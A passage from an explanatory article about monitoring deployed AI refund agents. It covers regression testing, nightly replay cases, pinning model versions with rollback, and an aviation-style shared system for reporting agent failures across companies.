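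An error of one percentage point is small for an agent that gets 70% of questions right, but it is half of the refund agent's 2% failure rate. A short test could therefore miss a rise to 3%, or 100 extra failures a month. The retailer would learn more by comparing the old and new models case by case. If the new model fails nine requests that the old one always handled correctly, an employee can read all nine in under an hour and look for a common cause.

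The supplier may also change the product without telling anyone. To detect changes, the retailer can run the same few hundred cases every night. Anthropic's own tests at first failed to reproduce the decline in Claude Code, so the nightly cases supplement the monitoring of live results. If the supplier allows it, the retailer can also stay on a fixed version of the model and test a new one with replay, shadow running and a small share of live cases before switching. Keeping the old version available lets the retailer switch back within minutes.

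### Learning from other companies' failures

A failure that happens once in 100,000 requests would appear at the refund desk about once every ten months. If 100 retailers of the same size use the same model, together they will see about ten a month. Any retailer that hears about one can add the case to its replay set before its own customers encounter it.

Aviation has the best-known system of this kind. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses and mistakes from pilots, air traffic controllers and others, and published them without names. The argument for doing the same with AI agents rests mostly on analogy. Pilots who fly the same type of aircraft have nearly identical machines and follow similar rules, but two refund agents that share a model may have different tools, instructions and policies, so a failure at one shop might be impossible at another. Retailers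 also compete, and a report of wrongful refusals could be used against them in court.

A useful report of a failure would have to include the model version, the agent's instructions, the sequence of tool calls and how someone noticed the failure. Many companies may not have this information, since some in Sinch's survey couldn't work out why their agent had failed. Nubank could produce such reports because it logs the inputs, outputs, delays and errors of every tool call and masks sensitive customer data.

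Some reports would lead to a fix that every company could use. If one retailer described how its agent refunded a customer twice after a timeout, the others could give each refund a unique number and have the payment system ignore repeats. Nubank already designs its agents' tools so that repeating a call has no further effect.
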